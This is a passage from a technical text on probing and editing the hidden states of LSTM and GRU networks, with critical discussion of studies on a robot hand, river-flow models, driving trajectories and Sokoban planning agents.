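The ball's velocity changes at every bounce, but other unobserved variables stay constant throughout a run, and the network has to infer them from how the world responds. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) trained an LSTM in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube with a five-fingered hand. Cube size, cube mass, gravity and many other parameters varied between simulated environments, and an algorithm gradually widened their ranges during training. The network received no explicit information about their values.

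They probed the state for four parameters: the three just named and the length of a simulation time step. The probe had one hidden layer of 64 units and estimated the probability that a parameter was above its average. Its input was the sum of the two LSTM vectors, $h + c$. In a standard LSTM, the two vectors can't cancel when added, because $h = o \odot \tanh(c)$ gives each hidden value the same sign as its cell value and a smaller magnitude. The sum therefore lies between one and two times the cell value. The cell state makes up most of the probe's input, but the probe's score can't show which vector holds the information.

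They fitted probes to states from 0.08, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 seconds into a run and tested them in new environments. Accuracy was near chance at the start and then rose to over 80% for cube size. For cube mass, it was only 50 to 60%, which may be no better than guessing. If the masses are spread evenly over the paper's listed range for the Rubik's cube, 36 to 158 grams, about 56% of them exceed the listed average of 90.2 grams, so a probe that always answered "above" would be right that often.

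Akkaya and colleagues suggest that size matters more than mass for turning the cube's faces. A second network, trained to reorient a plain block, stored more information about mass. They think this is because it tosses the block around, which requires the right amount of force.

In another version of the probe, they divided the range of cube sizes into eight equal bins and had the probe assign a probability $p_i$ to each. The uncertainty in such a prediction is its entropy:

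$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{8} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If all eight bins are equally likely, $H$ is 3 bits. It fell by about 0.9 bits within five seconds and later leveled off at about 2.0 bits, so the probe had narrowed the size to the equivalent of four equally likely bins, roughly half the range. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the network stores only as much as it needs. That may be right, but they trained this probe only on states from 4.8 seconds into a run, so it might miss information that the network stores differently later. Entropy also depends on the probe's confidence, so an overconfident probe would make the gain look too large.

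Networks trained in more varied environments held more information about size. Four networks trained on the block task were probed at 4.8 seconds, and accuracy rose from 68% to 75%, 79% and 83% as the training environments became more varied. The paper gives training times of 0.64, 4.37 and 13.76 days for the first three networks, so longer training may account for some of the increase.

These comparisons use only chance as a baseline, which is weak here because the network receives the fingertip positions and the cube's pose, and fingers wrapped around a larger cube are further apart. A probe on the current observation would show how much of the 80% requires memory.

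An experiment without a probe gives better evidence that memory matters. Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the whole cube 50 times. The first flip took longest, and the average time later settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. In some trials, they reset the LSTM's state after the 10th and 30th flips without changing the physics. The next flip took markedly longer, and then the times fell again. The slowdown was smaller than at the start of a trial because the cube was already well placed in the hand. The probe's timing is consistent with this, since most of the information about size appeared in the LSTM's state within five seconds, about the length of the first flip.

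A reset erases the whole state, so it can't show that the network used its estimate of cube size in particular. They also tried the reverse, changing the physics while keeping the state. The hand then failed more often than after a reset, which would make sense if an outdated estimate is worse than none. But the failures could also have increased because trials that reached the 10th flip had probably drawn easier physics than average, so a fresh draw would tend to be harder.

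### Snow and soil water in river models

In hydrology, accumulated snow can be an unobserved variable. A model that forecasts a river's flow receives the daily weather, but the flow in May also depends on how much snow has piled up since November.

Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained one small LSTM, with 10 cells, for each of two American river basins. In the first basin, 56% of the precipitation fell at temperatures below freezing, and in the second, none did. Each network received a year of daily precipitation, temperatures, solar radiation and vapor pressure, and predicted the river's flow on the last day. On test years, the networks scored 0.76 and 0.72 on hydrologists' standard measure, which has the same formula as $R^2$.

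The team then correlated each cell with the amount of water in the snow and in two soil layers. They had no measurements of these amounts, so they used values from an established hydrological model. In both basins, several cells correlated strongly with both soil layers. In the snowy basin, some cells also correlated strongly with the snow.

They used integrated gradients to examine the best of these "snow cells" over one sample year. This method gradually changes the input from all zeros to the real weather and adds up how strongly the cell responds to each variable along the way. Precipitation raised the cell's value and solar radiation lowered it, but both mattered only when the temperature was around or below freezing. The value began to rise in October, when the temperature dropped, and fell as the weather warmed. This is more convincing than the correlation alone, because almost anything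 with a yearly rhythm correlates with snow, but it covers only one cell in one year.

Lees and colleagues looked at the whole cell state and at many more rivers. They trained one LSTM with 64 cells to predict river flow in 669 British catchments from rainfall, temperature, potential evaporation and 21 fixed catchment attributes, such as soil type. Then they fitted linear probes for soil moisture at four depths and for snow depth. The target values came from ERA5-Land, a global reconstruction of land conditions. ERA5-Land is itself model output, so the probes test agreement with another model rather than with measurements on the ground.

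For each variable, they fitted a single set of weights $\beta$ to all the catchments by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert C\beta - y\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\rho\lVert\beta\rVert_1 + \frac{\alpha(1-\rho)}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2$$

Each of the $n$ rows of $C$ is the cell state for one catchment on one day, and $y$ contains the true values. The middle term sums the absolute values of the weights and pushes uninformative weights to exactly zero. The last term sums the squared weights and tends to spread weight across correlated cells. They set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\rho$ to 0.15.

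The median correlation across catchments was 0.85, 0.90 and 0.89 for the three upper soil layers and 0.77 for the deepest. For snow, it was 0.84 in the 33 catchments with more than 5% snowfall. The paper's abstract describes the results as an $R^2$ above 0.8, but these figures are correlations. Their squares are 0.72, 0.81, 0.79, 0.59 and 0.71, and only one exceeds 0.8. The paper also labels the soil scores as training-period results, and it calls the years in the snow plots a test period in one place and a training dataset in another, so it is unclear how well the probes work on years they were not trained on.

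The two control experiments are the most useful part of the study. In one, Lees and colleagues paired the states from each catchment with the soil moisture of another. In the other, they shifted the data by 180 days. They fitted new probes each time.

| Soil layer | Correct pairing | Another catchment | Shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
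| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

(The correct pairings in this experiment score a little differently from the main results, especially for the deepest layer.)

States from the wrong catchment still give a correlation of about 0.7, because wet and dry spells affect much of Britain at the same time. Catchment-specific information therefore adds only about 0.15. The half-year shift shows roughly how much of the correlation comes from the seasons. Shifting a smooth yearly cycle by six months inverts it, and a new probe can correct for this by flipping the signs of its weights, so a state that contained only the season would score about as well as before. The scores fall substantially in the upper two layers and less in the third, where a slow yearly cycle probably explains more of the soil moisture.

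Neither control tries to predict soil moisture from the raw weather instead of the state. A running total of rainfall, with older rain fading out over a few weeks, might predict it nearly as well. If it did, the LSTM would still have had to compute such a total, but calling that total "soil moisture" would overstate what it represents.

Lees and colleagues also fitted a probe to satellite estimates of soil moisture. The median correlation was lower, at 0.64, but the satellite estimates and ERA5-Land have a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other. Uncertainty about the true values limits how well any probe can perform here.

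The snow probe failed when it was first fitted to all 669 catchments. Every weight came out as zero, because snow matters in so few catchments that the penalty on the weights outweighed the gain in fit. With the same LSTM, the probe worked when fitted to only the 33 snowy catchments. A probe can therefore fail because of the data it is fitted to.

The linear probes also got the average level wrong in catchments that were much wetter or drier than the rest, although they followed the ups and downs well. Correlation doesn't detect this kind of error, as with the probe in our example that was always 3 too high. A nonlinear probe with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units largely removed the error, and Lees and colleagues take this as evidence that the state contains each catchment's average. Hewitt and Liang's argument gives a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. The LSTM receives fixed facts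 about every catchment, so its state may identify the catchment, and a flexible probe could memorize the average for each one. Testing the probe on catchments that it had never encountered would show whether it had done this.

### What fades from a driving model's state

Fitting a separate probe at each of several time steps can show what information a state loses. Mammen and colleagues did this with a 32-dimensional GRU, which they trained on 100-step highway maneuvers in which a nearby car changes lanes. Each input consisted of the time, the car's sideways position and its forward speed. They probed the state at steps 10, 50 and 99 for facts about the whole maneuver. The table gives the $R^2$ for some of these facts.

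| Variable | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways position at the start | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Speed at the start | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Acceleration during the lane change | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Sideways position at the end | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Speed at the end | 0.79 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The starting position fades almost completely from the state. One would expect this of a network that predicts how a car will continue, since the lane the car came from soon stops mattering.

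The perfect scores at step 99 don't require memory, because the car's final position and speed are in the input by then. The 0.55 for the starting speed may not reflect memory either. Cars that end a maneuver fast usually started it fast, and the score of 0.79 for the final speed at step 10, long before the maneuver ends, shows how much one part of the drive predicts another. A probe on the last input alone might reach 0.55 even if the state kept no trace of the start.

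As a different baseline, Mammen and colleagues compressed the full trajectory with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums that preserve the most variation, and fitted the same probes to the result. At steps 50 and 99, the GRU's state never beat this baseline by more than 0.006 for any variable. At step 99, it scored 0.13 on the starting position, while the baseline scored 0.996. The comparison favors the baseline, which receives all 100 steps at once, while the GRU has received only half of them at step 50. Compressing only the steps so far would have been fairer.

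The GRU also modeled driving poorly. In five of the six maneuver types, fewer than half of its trajectories stayed within the physical limits that Mammen and colleagues set, compared with at least 75% of the real ones. The researchers built it as a simple demonstration and advise treating its numbers as illustrative. A better model might retain either more or less of the start than this one did.

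### Where the variable is, and whether the network uses it

A probe's largest weights do not necessarily show where a variable is stored. Suppose two dimensions of a state both hold the ball's velocity exactly. A linear probe can give them weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or ½ and ½ and make the same predictions. A penalty on squared weights favors the equal split, while a penalty on absolute weights is the same for all three. The weights therefore depend partly on the researcher's choice of penalty.

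Duplicates like these are likely in practice. Lees and colleagues point out that they trained their LSTM with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages it to store the same information in more than one place. For snow, they plotted the two cells with the largest weights. One of these, cell 48, rises in winter and barely changes in summer. That makes it a good candidate for closer study, but other cells may hold the same information.

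Testing whether the network uses the variable requires an intervention. Mammen and colleagues edited the internal vector of their non-recurrent model to see how its maneuvers changed, but they did not report such a test for the GRU. For the river model, one could increase the April cell state along the direction the snow probe found and check whether the predicted flow rises when the weather warms.

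## Testing whether variables are stored and used separately

Suppose one probe reads the pool ball's x-velocity from the state and another reads its y-velocity. If both succeed, the state contains both velocities, but the network may not store them separately. Each velocity may have its own dimensions (the strong sense of separate storage), only its own direction in state space (the weak sense), or neither. Anyone who wants to edit one velocity without changing the other needs to know which of these is true.

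### The same two velocities, drawn three ways

A graph can show the first state dimension on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. If $v_x$ and $v_y$ each take whole values from −2 to 2, a dot marks the state for each of the 25 combinations.

The two velocity components are stored separately in the strong sense if the first dimension holds $v_x$ and the second holds $v_y$. The dots then form a square with its sides parallel to the axes. A bounce off a side wall that turns the velocity (2, 1) into (−2, 1) changes only the first dimension, so the dot moves horizontally.

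Turning the square by 45 degrees, so that it stands on a corner, gives the earlier state that holds $v_x + v_y$ and $v_x - v_y$, apart from scale and reflection. The same bounce now changes both dimensions, moving the dot from (3, 1) to (−1, −3). But a change in $v_x$ alone always moves the dot along one diagonal, and a change in $v_y$ alone moves it along the other, so the velocities are separate only in the weak sense.

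The third drawing shows the square squeezed onto a line. If the state keeps only $v_x + v_y$, the velocities (2, 1) and (1, 2) map to the same point, so no probe can distinguish them. The packed number $10v_x + v_y$ avoids such collisions by placing the columns of dots end to end, but the variables still aren't separate, even in the weak sense.

### The importance-matrix score

Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed a score for the strong sense in 2018. It starts from a matrix $R$, whose entry $R_{ij}$ measures how much a probe for variable $j$ relies on dimension $i$. For a linear probe, $R_{ij}$ can be the absolute value of the probe's weight on dimension $i$, if the researcher first rescales all dimensions to the same spread.

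Dividing each row by its sum gives shares $P_{ij}$. The score of a dimension is one minus the entropy of its shares, with the logarithm taken to base $K$, the number of variables:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}$$

A dimension that is important for only one variable scores 1, and a dimension that is equally important for all of them scores 0. The overall score is the mean of the $D_i$, weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance in the matrix.

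| Dimension | Importance for $v_x$ | Importance for $v_y$ | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

For dimension 1, the entropy is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.47$, so the score is 0.53. Neither probe uses dimension 4, so it has no weight. The overall score is $(0.53 + 0.53 + 0)/3 = 0.35$. A nine-to-one split scores only about half because even a small impurity raises entropy considerably.

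The same calculation on the columns, with logarithms to base 4 because there are four dimensions, measures how concentrated each variable is. Both columns score 0.38. This score falls when a network spreads a variable over many dimensions, even if each of those dimensions encodes only that variable.

In the rotated state, each probe relies equally on both dimensions, so both rows of the matrix are (0.5, 0.5) and the score is 0. A linear probe can still read both velocities exactly, so a low score rules out separation in the strong sense but not in the weak sense. The matrix is computed from probe weights, so when dimensions duplicate each other, it depends on the penalty the researcher chooses. The score also needs a baseline, such as an untrained network, because a split of 0.7 to 0.3 already scores 0.12.

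### Angles between probes, and combinations the probe has not met

For the weak sense, a researcher can compare the weight vectors $w_x$ and $w_y$ of two linear probes:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_x \cdot w_y}{\lVert w_x\rVert\,\lVert w_y\rVert}$$

In the rotated state, the probe weights are (½, ½) and (½, −½). Their dot product is 0, so the angle between them is 90 degrees. In a skewed state that holds $v_x + v_y$ and $v_y$, the weights are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the angle is 135 degrees. Both probes are still exact, but editing the state along one probe's weights now changes both readings. Adding (1, −1), the weights of the $v_x$ probe, raises the reading of $v_x$ by 2 and lowers the reading of $v_y$ by 1. To change $v_x$ alone, one has to add a multiple of (1, 0), which leaves the reading of $v_y$ unchanged.

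An angle near 90 degrees between two probes' directions is weak evidence by itself that the variables are stored separately. In a state with 64 dimensions, two random directions typically lie within about 7 degrees of a right angle. The angle is informative only if both probes also predict well.

Another test is to fit a probe on some combinations of values and evaluate it on others. For the pool ball, we might fit the probe for $v_x$ without any runs in which the ball moves both left and down, then test it on those runs. If $v_x$ has its own direction in the state space, the probe should be as accurate on those runs as on the others.

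A state with one dimension for each of the four combinations (right-up, right-down, left-up and left-down) would fail this test. The dimension for the current combination is 1 and the others are 0. A linear probe fitted on all four combinations tells left from right perfectly. If the left-down runs are left out, the left-down dimension is always 0 during fitting, so a small penalty on squared weights keeps its weight at 0. The probe's output on left-down runs is then just its constant, which is +⅓ here (with right as +1 and left as −1), so it predicts "right" every time.

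*Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) applied both tests to recurrent networks with 64 units. Each trial had a hidden point with two coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5. At each of 20 steps, the network received a new noisy copy of the point, scrambled by a fixed random network. At the end of the trial, it had to answer many yes-or-no questions at once, each about which side of a given line the point was on. It never had to report the coordinates.

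A linear probe for the coordinates, fitted on three quadrants and tested on the fourth, reached a median $r^2$ of 0.96, only slightly below the 0.97 reached by a probe fitted on all four. By the paper's formula, a perfect average of 20 noisy copies would reach about 0.98. The angle between the two probe directions approached 90 degrees as the number of questions grew well beyond the number of coordinates. When Vafidis and colleagues used more coordinates than questions, the probes generalized badly. The main result also held for LSTMs.

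The way the questions were posed also mattered. In a smaller experiment, the network received a cue indicating which of two questions to answer. It kept a separate line of stable states for each question, and a probe could not recover the two coordinates.

These results do not show separation in the strong sense. Only about 10% of the units in the main network were active at any moment, but units typically responded to both coordinates, so the network would probably have a low importance-matrix score. Vafidis and colleagues conclude that scores based on single units can miss a well-organized state, and they define separation by directions instead. Their definition is reasonable for researchers who read states with probes, but less helpful for those who want to plot a single dimension and recognize the velocity in it.

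### When single units specialize

A linear readout works equally well on the square and on the rotated square, so something else must cause a network's variables to line up with its units. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) identifies one such cause for networks whose units cannot go below zero and whose training penalizes large activity and large weights.

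Suppose $v_x$ and $v_y$ each range from −1 to 1, are uncorrelated and average zero. A unit that holds $v_x$ needs an offset of 1 to stay nonnegative, and so does a unit that holds $v_y$. Together, the two offsets add 1² + 1² = 2 to the penalty on squared activity. If both velocities are ever −1 together, a mixed unit that holds $v_x + v_y$ needs an offset of 2, which adds 4, so separate units have the lower penalty. But if the ball is never fast along both axes at once, so that $|v_x| + |v_y|$ stays at or below 1, the mixed unit needs an offset of only 1, which adds 1, so mixing has the lower penalty.

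According to this argument, two variables can be correlated and still end up in separate units, as long as every combination of their extreme values occurs at least occasionally in the data. The paper proves an exact condition for a simple linear network without recurrence, then tests the idea on recurrent networks.

In the first recurrent test, linear networks had to produce two cosine waves. Different units carried different waves if the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, so that the waves eventually came close to every combination of values. If one frequency was a whole multiple of the other, large corners of the square of possible combinations stayed empty, and the units mixed the waves. Nonlinear networks that set negative values to zero showed the same pattern. In another test, networks of this nonlinear type learned to reproduce the activity of a second, randomly weighted network.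 Removing the corner combinations from the training data made their units less specialized, while correlations that left the corners in place had little effect on specialization.

In a third test, a linear recurrent network navigated rooms and had to report its own position and its displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward was in one of two fixed places, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Units specialized in either position or reward even when most rooms had fixed rewards. They mixed the two only when every room had fixed rewards.

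These results do not directly apply to LSTMs or GRUs, whose states can be positive or negative and whose training often includes no penalty on activity. In the paper's test on a nonrecurrent network, units did not specialize when the constraints were missing.

Dorrell and colleagues also show how a unit that encodes one variable can appear to encode several. They trained a network to track its displacement from three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit specialized in one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find that the units encoding the third seem to respond to both, because its position is correlated with theirs. They therefore measure specialization by how much a unit reveals about one variable once all the others are known, but this works only for recorded variables.

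### Editing the state

Only an intervention can show whether the network uses the velocities it stores. Four kinds of edit are common:

- *Zeroing* sets a dimension to 0.
- *Clamping* holds a dimension at a chosen value for many steps.
- *Swapping* copies a dimension's value from a different run.
- *Pushing* adds a multiple of a probe's weight vector, $h' = h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

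Zeroing a dimension is the crudest way to test what it stores. If the dimension holds a ball's velocity, 0 means "standing still", so zeroing changes the stored velocity instead of removing it. Many researchers substitute the dimension's average instead. Swapping in a value from another run has the advantage of using only values the network really produces.

Suppose the pool ball is at (4, 5) with velocity (2, 1) in run A, and has velocity (−1, 3) in run B. If the network stores $v_x$ in its own dimension and uses it, copying that dimension's value from B into A should change the next predicted position from (6, 6) to (3, 6). The ball should now move left, with its y-path unchanged. If the edit also changes the y-path, it shows that the dimension affects the output, but not that it holds $v_x$ alone.

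The rotated state fails this test. It holds (3, 1) in run A and (2, −4) in run B. Swapping only the first dimension gives (2, 1), which corresponds to a velocity of (1.5, 0.5), so both paths change. Swapping along the $v_x$ direction works. With perpendicular probe directions the formula is

$$h' = h_A + \frac{w_x \cdot h_B - w_x \cdot h_A}{\lVert w_x\rVert^2}\, w_x$$

and it gives (0, −2), which corresponds to the intended velocity of (−1, 1). One pair of swaps can therefore distinguish the strong sense from the weak one. Two controls help. Swapping the same number of randomly chosen dimensions should have less effect, and swapping between two runs with equal $v_x$ should have none.

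The effect of an edit also depends on when it is made. In the hand-built network for the one-dimensional ball, $a$ is the last position and $b$ is the velocity. Editing $b$ between two steps does nothing because the network recomputes it as $x_t - a_{t-1}$, which is also why editing $a$ between steps changes the velocity. An edit of $b$ has an effect only if it comes after the update and before the output, and it lasts only if the network then receives its own predictions as inputs instead of the true positions.

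### Why an edit can fail

An edit can put the network into a state it never visits. Suppose a third dimension holds the ball's speed. Setting $v_x$ to 10 while the speed is still 2 creates a combination that no real run produces, so training never shaped the network's response to it. The predictions may be nonsense even if the network normally uses $v_x$ as the researcher supposed. A swap can also create an unrealistic combination, even though each value is realistic.

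Backup copies cause the opposite problem. If dimensions 7 and 90 both hold $v_x$ and the output averages them, swapping dimension 7 produces only half the expected turn. If the output uses dimension 90 alone, swapping dimension 7 does nothing. A researcher who tests one dimension at a time could then conclude that the network ignores the velocity. One remedy is to fit a probe, remove its direction from the state, and repeat on what is left until no probe succeeds, then edit all the probes' directions at once.

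An edit that changes the outputs as predicted is strong evidence, provided random edits of the same size don't have the same effect. An edit that leaves the outputs unchanged is harder to interpret.

### Rerouting a Sokoban agent

The most complete set of such experiments uses Sokoban agents. The study of path channels and two earlier papers examine the same network design, which has three convolutional LSTM layers that run three times before every move. In each layer, the hidden state and the cell state each have 32 numbers for every square of the board.

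In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for two kinds of plan in the cell state. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. Both probes chose among up, down, left, right and never. Each received only the 32 numbers at its square, so it had 160 weights. Bush and colleagues fitted the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than probes on the raw board, and adding the eight neighboring squares barely helped. The network therefore stores its plan for each square largely at the matching place in its state. This means the squares are separate in the strong sense, but it doesn't show how the directions are divided among the 32 numbers at one square.

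They then edited the state by adding probe vectors to it. They built 200 levels (25 designs, each in eight rotations and reflections) in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They added the probe vector for "never" at each step on every square of the short route. They also added the vector for the required direction on the first square of the long route until the agent or box had moved. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar length.

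| Layer edited | Long walk, probe vectors | Long walk, random vectors | Long push, probe vectors | Long push, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often. These levels offer only two sensible routes, so anything that disturbs the short one may send the agent along the other. Their success rate also varied widely between the five sets of random vectors, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points. The probe vectors still succeeded clearly more often in most columns. The margin was smallest, at 25 points, for pushing a box by editing layer 1.

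The push succeeded less often when Bush and colleagues made it too weak or too strong. Editing more squares along the long option helped when the push was weak but hurt when it was strong. They attribute the failures at high strength to the push moving the network into states outside its normal range.

A further experiment steered the agent towards better play. In 200 other levels, the agent tended to push the nearest box onto a target at the mouth of a corridor, blocking the way to another box. It solved none of these levels unaided, but adding the vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the near box aside, let it solve some of them. The edits' effects varied by layer. In layer 2, editing the agent's path was highly successful, while editing the box's path did no better than adding random vectors. A researcher who had tried only the box edit in layer 2 might have concluded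 that box plans have no influence.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes in ordinary difficult levels. Their probes received both the hidden state and the cell state. They made the smallest change that raised the probe's output for the desired direction to a chosen value and set its outputs for the other directions to zero, rather than adding a fixed vector. Fixing the other outputs addresses the skew problem. They then checked whether the agent's next relevant move followed the edit. The table also includes two probes that predict which box the agent will move next and which target it will fill next.

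| Probe | Prediction score (F1) | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but edits along the next-box probe almost never change the agent's play. A good prediction score is therefore a poor guide to whether an edit will have an effect.

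For the best-case column, the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end. They added this column because the agent seemed not to follow edits that would trap a box against a wall. That may be true, but three attempts are also more likely than one to produce a success by chance. If each attempt worked independently 49.3% of the time, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. The best-case rate of 82.5% therefore adds little to the average as evidence about dead ends.

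The agent often recovered from edits. An edit that favored one of two equally good plans could lock the agent into that plan. But when an edit favored a worse plan, the agent usually found and followed a better one after the editing stopped. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that some edits failed because they changed only the square where the box or agent stood, while neighboring squares still held the old plan. This would be the backup problem in a real network, but they did not test the explanation by editing the neighboring squares as well.

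The 7.1% for the agent's direction seems to contradict the success rates above 90% that Bush and colleagues report for walking. However, they edited several squares over a whole game in hand-built levels, while the 7.1% comes from edits at a single time step in difficult levels. The 2025 paper on path channels suggests another reason for the gap. The channels for the agent's own path matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The tests on difficult levels included both pushing and walking, while the edit in the hand-built walking levels applied to a stretch where the agent only walks.

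In that paper, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced probes with channels they had labeled by inspection. At 10,000 moments of play, they edited the channels according to the labels to make the agent take an alternative action, and counted how often it did. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe, a small difference given the margins of error of 2.1 and 2.5 points. Editing the agent channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The researchers attribute the improvement to the fact that probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The two methods may not have been tested on equally difficult levels, because the paper's default test levels are of medium difficulty and the earlier probes were tested on hard ones.

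Two small groups of channels that hold the agent's immediate next action gave the highest scores, 98.9% and 99.7%. These channels feed almost directly into the choice of move, so their scores show where the network reads off its decision but not how it stores a longer plan.

The evidence for separate storage is mixed. The 20 box channels are separate in the strong sense, with three for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. But 29 channels combine directions, so a direction is not stored only in its own channels.

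Replacing the LSTM's cell state with its average at the start of each move lowered the share of levels solved by about 21%, but doing the same to the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any. This unexpected result implies that most of the information passed from one move to the next went through the hidden state. Someone who edited only the cell state could have missed much of it.

Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network to test how its channels interact. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, down then right or right then down, the stronger route normally suppresses the other within a few steps. When they removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. In another level, the plan ran into a wall, and negative values spread back along the path and erased it. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the path was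 not erased and the agent planned a route through the wall.

The success rates in the two papers by Taufeeque's group measure how often the targeted move changed. They do not measure whether the plans for the other boxes stayed the same, which would be the counterpart of an unchanged y-path. Bush and colleagues' criterion comes closer, because the agent had to take the longer route and still solve the whole level. An edit that ruined the rest of the plan would usually have failed.

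## Why LSTM and GRU states are harder to read

In the Sokoban agent, every number in the state corresponded to a square of the board, so researchers knew where to start looking. Most LSTMs and GRUs have no such layout, and several features of their design and training make their states hard to read. Even so, Karpathy could recognize the quote cell by eye, and linear probes recovered soil moisture fairly well from the river-flow LSTM.

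### Gates that never quite close

Gates leak because the sigmoid function would reach 0 only at an input of minus infinity, as Gumbsch and colleagues point out. If a GRU's update gate stays at 0.01, each step multiplies the weight of the old value by 0.99. After 100 steps the remaining weight is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The other 63% lies on the candidates of those 100 steps, with the latest counting most. If the dimension held a velocity of 0.2 and the candidates average zero, it now reads 0.07. An LSTM with a forget gate at 0.99 loses its old value at the same rate. The gate has to be much closer to 0 to preserve a value for long:

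| Update gate | Input to the sigmoid | Weight of the old value after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 37% |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | −9.2 | 99% |

The first row also applies to a forget gate at 0.9, the threshold Karpathy and colleagues used to identify cells that hold their values. A cell whose forget gate stays just above that threshold still loses almost all of its stored value within 100 characters.

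Rounding can close the gate for practical purposes if its value is small enough, but training does little to make it that small. In the usual 32-bit format, numbers near 0.2 are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart, and any change smaller than half that gap disappears. Once the sigmoid's input is below about −19, the gate is under 6 × 10⁻⁹, so no candidate between −1 and 1 can change a stored 0.2. Lowering the gate from 0.0001 to 6 × 10⁻⁹ preserves only about 1% more of the stored value over 100 steps. The sigmoid is also nearly flat at such low values, so the training signal that would lower the gate further almost vanishes.

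A leaking dimension can also stay still if the candidate matches the old value. The GRU's update can be written as

$$h_t - h_{t-1} = z_t \odot (\tilde{h}_t - h_{t-1})$$

and the right side is zero when the two agree, however open the gate is. Suppose a dimension receives no input and its candidate is $\tanh(2h)$. The candidate equals the old value at 0 and at about ±0.96. A stored 0.96 therefore stays at 0.96, and the leak even pulls nearby values back to it. But a stored 0.5 has a candidate of 0.76, so with the gate at 0.01 it rises by 0.0026 in the first step and keeps rising towards 0.96. Such a dimension can hold a yes-or-no fact, such as the ball's direction, for as long as necessary. It can't hold an arbitrary speed.

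This may be how some readable cells work. With a forget gate at 0.99, only 10% of the quote cell's initial value would remain after a quotation of 230 characters. Either the gate was closer to 1 or the network kept refreshing the value.

### Inputs and memory in the same numbers

Suppose a GRU predicts the ball's next position through a weighted sum of its state, $\hat{y}_t = w \cdot h_t + b$. While the ball rolls right, the correct predictions are 6, 8 and 10, so

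$$w \cdot (h_t - h_{t-1}) = 2$$

at every step. At least one dimension has to change each time, even though the velocity is constant. Gumbsch and colleagues make the same point in reverse: a GRU with a constant state gives constant outputs.

An LSTM has more freedom because its output gate depends on the current input, so the gate can scale each stored value up or down even when the cell state is constant. For the ball, one cell can hold a constant 1 while its output gate rises with the ball's position, which makes its hidden value follow the position. A second cell can hold the velocity, and the readout can add the two to approximate the next position. The hidden state carries the last position into the next step, which helps the gates detect a bounce. The cell state of this LSTM changes only at bounces, but ordinary training doesn't favor it over an LSTM whose cells each hold some position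 and some velocity.

Observed information doesn't make the state harder to read if it has its own dimensions, as in the hand-built network that kept the position in $a$ and the velocity in $b$. In a trained network, though, the researcher doesn't know in advance which movements in the plot come from the current input and which come from memory.

Guevara Garban, Chemisky and colleagues ran into this problem in *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction coupling recurrent neural networks* (journal volume dated 2027), where they trained a two-layer LSTM to predict the average stress in a metal plate with a hole from the average strain. The stress depends on the loading history, because strain beyond a certain point deforms the metal permanently. Engineers describe this history with an internal variable, the accumulated plastic strain, which grows while the metal deforms permanently and stays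 constant while it only stretches elastically.

Most of the 64 hidden units did neither. The researchers conclude that the LSTM seems to encode a mixture of quantities that change quickly during elastic stretching, such as stress, and variables that track permanent change. They do not identify the parts of this mixture. In the abstract, they sound more positive and suggest a low-dimensional structure related to the material's internal variables.

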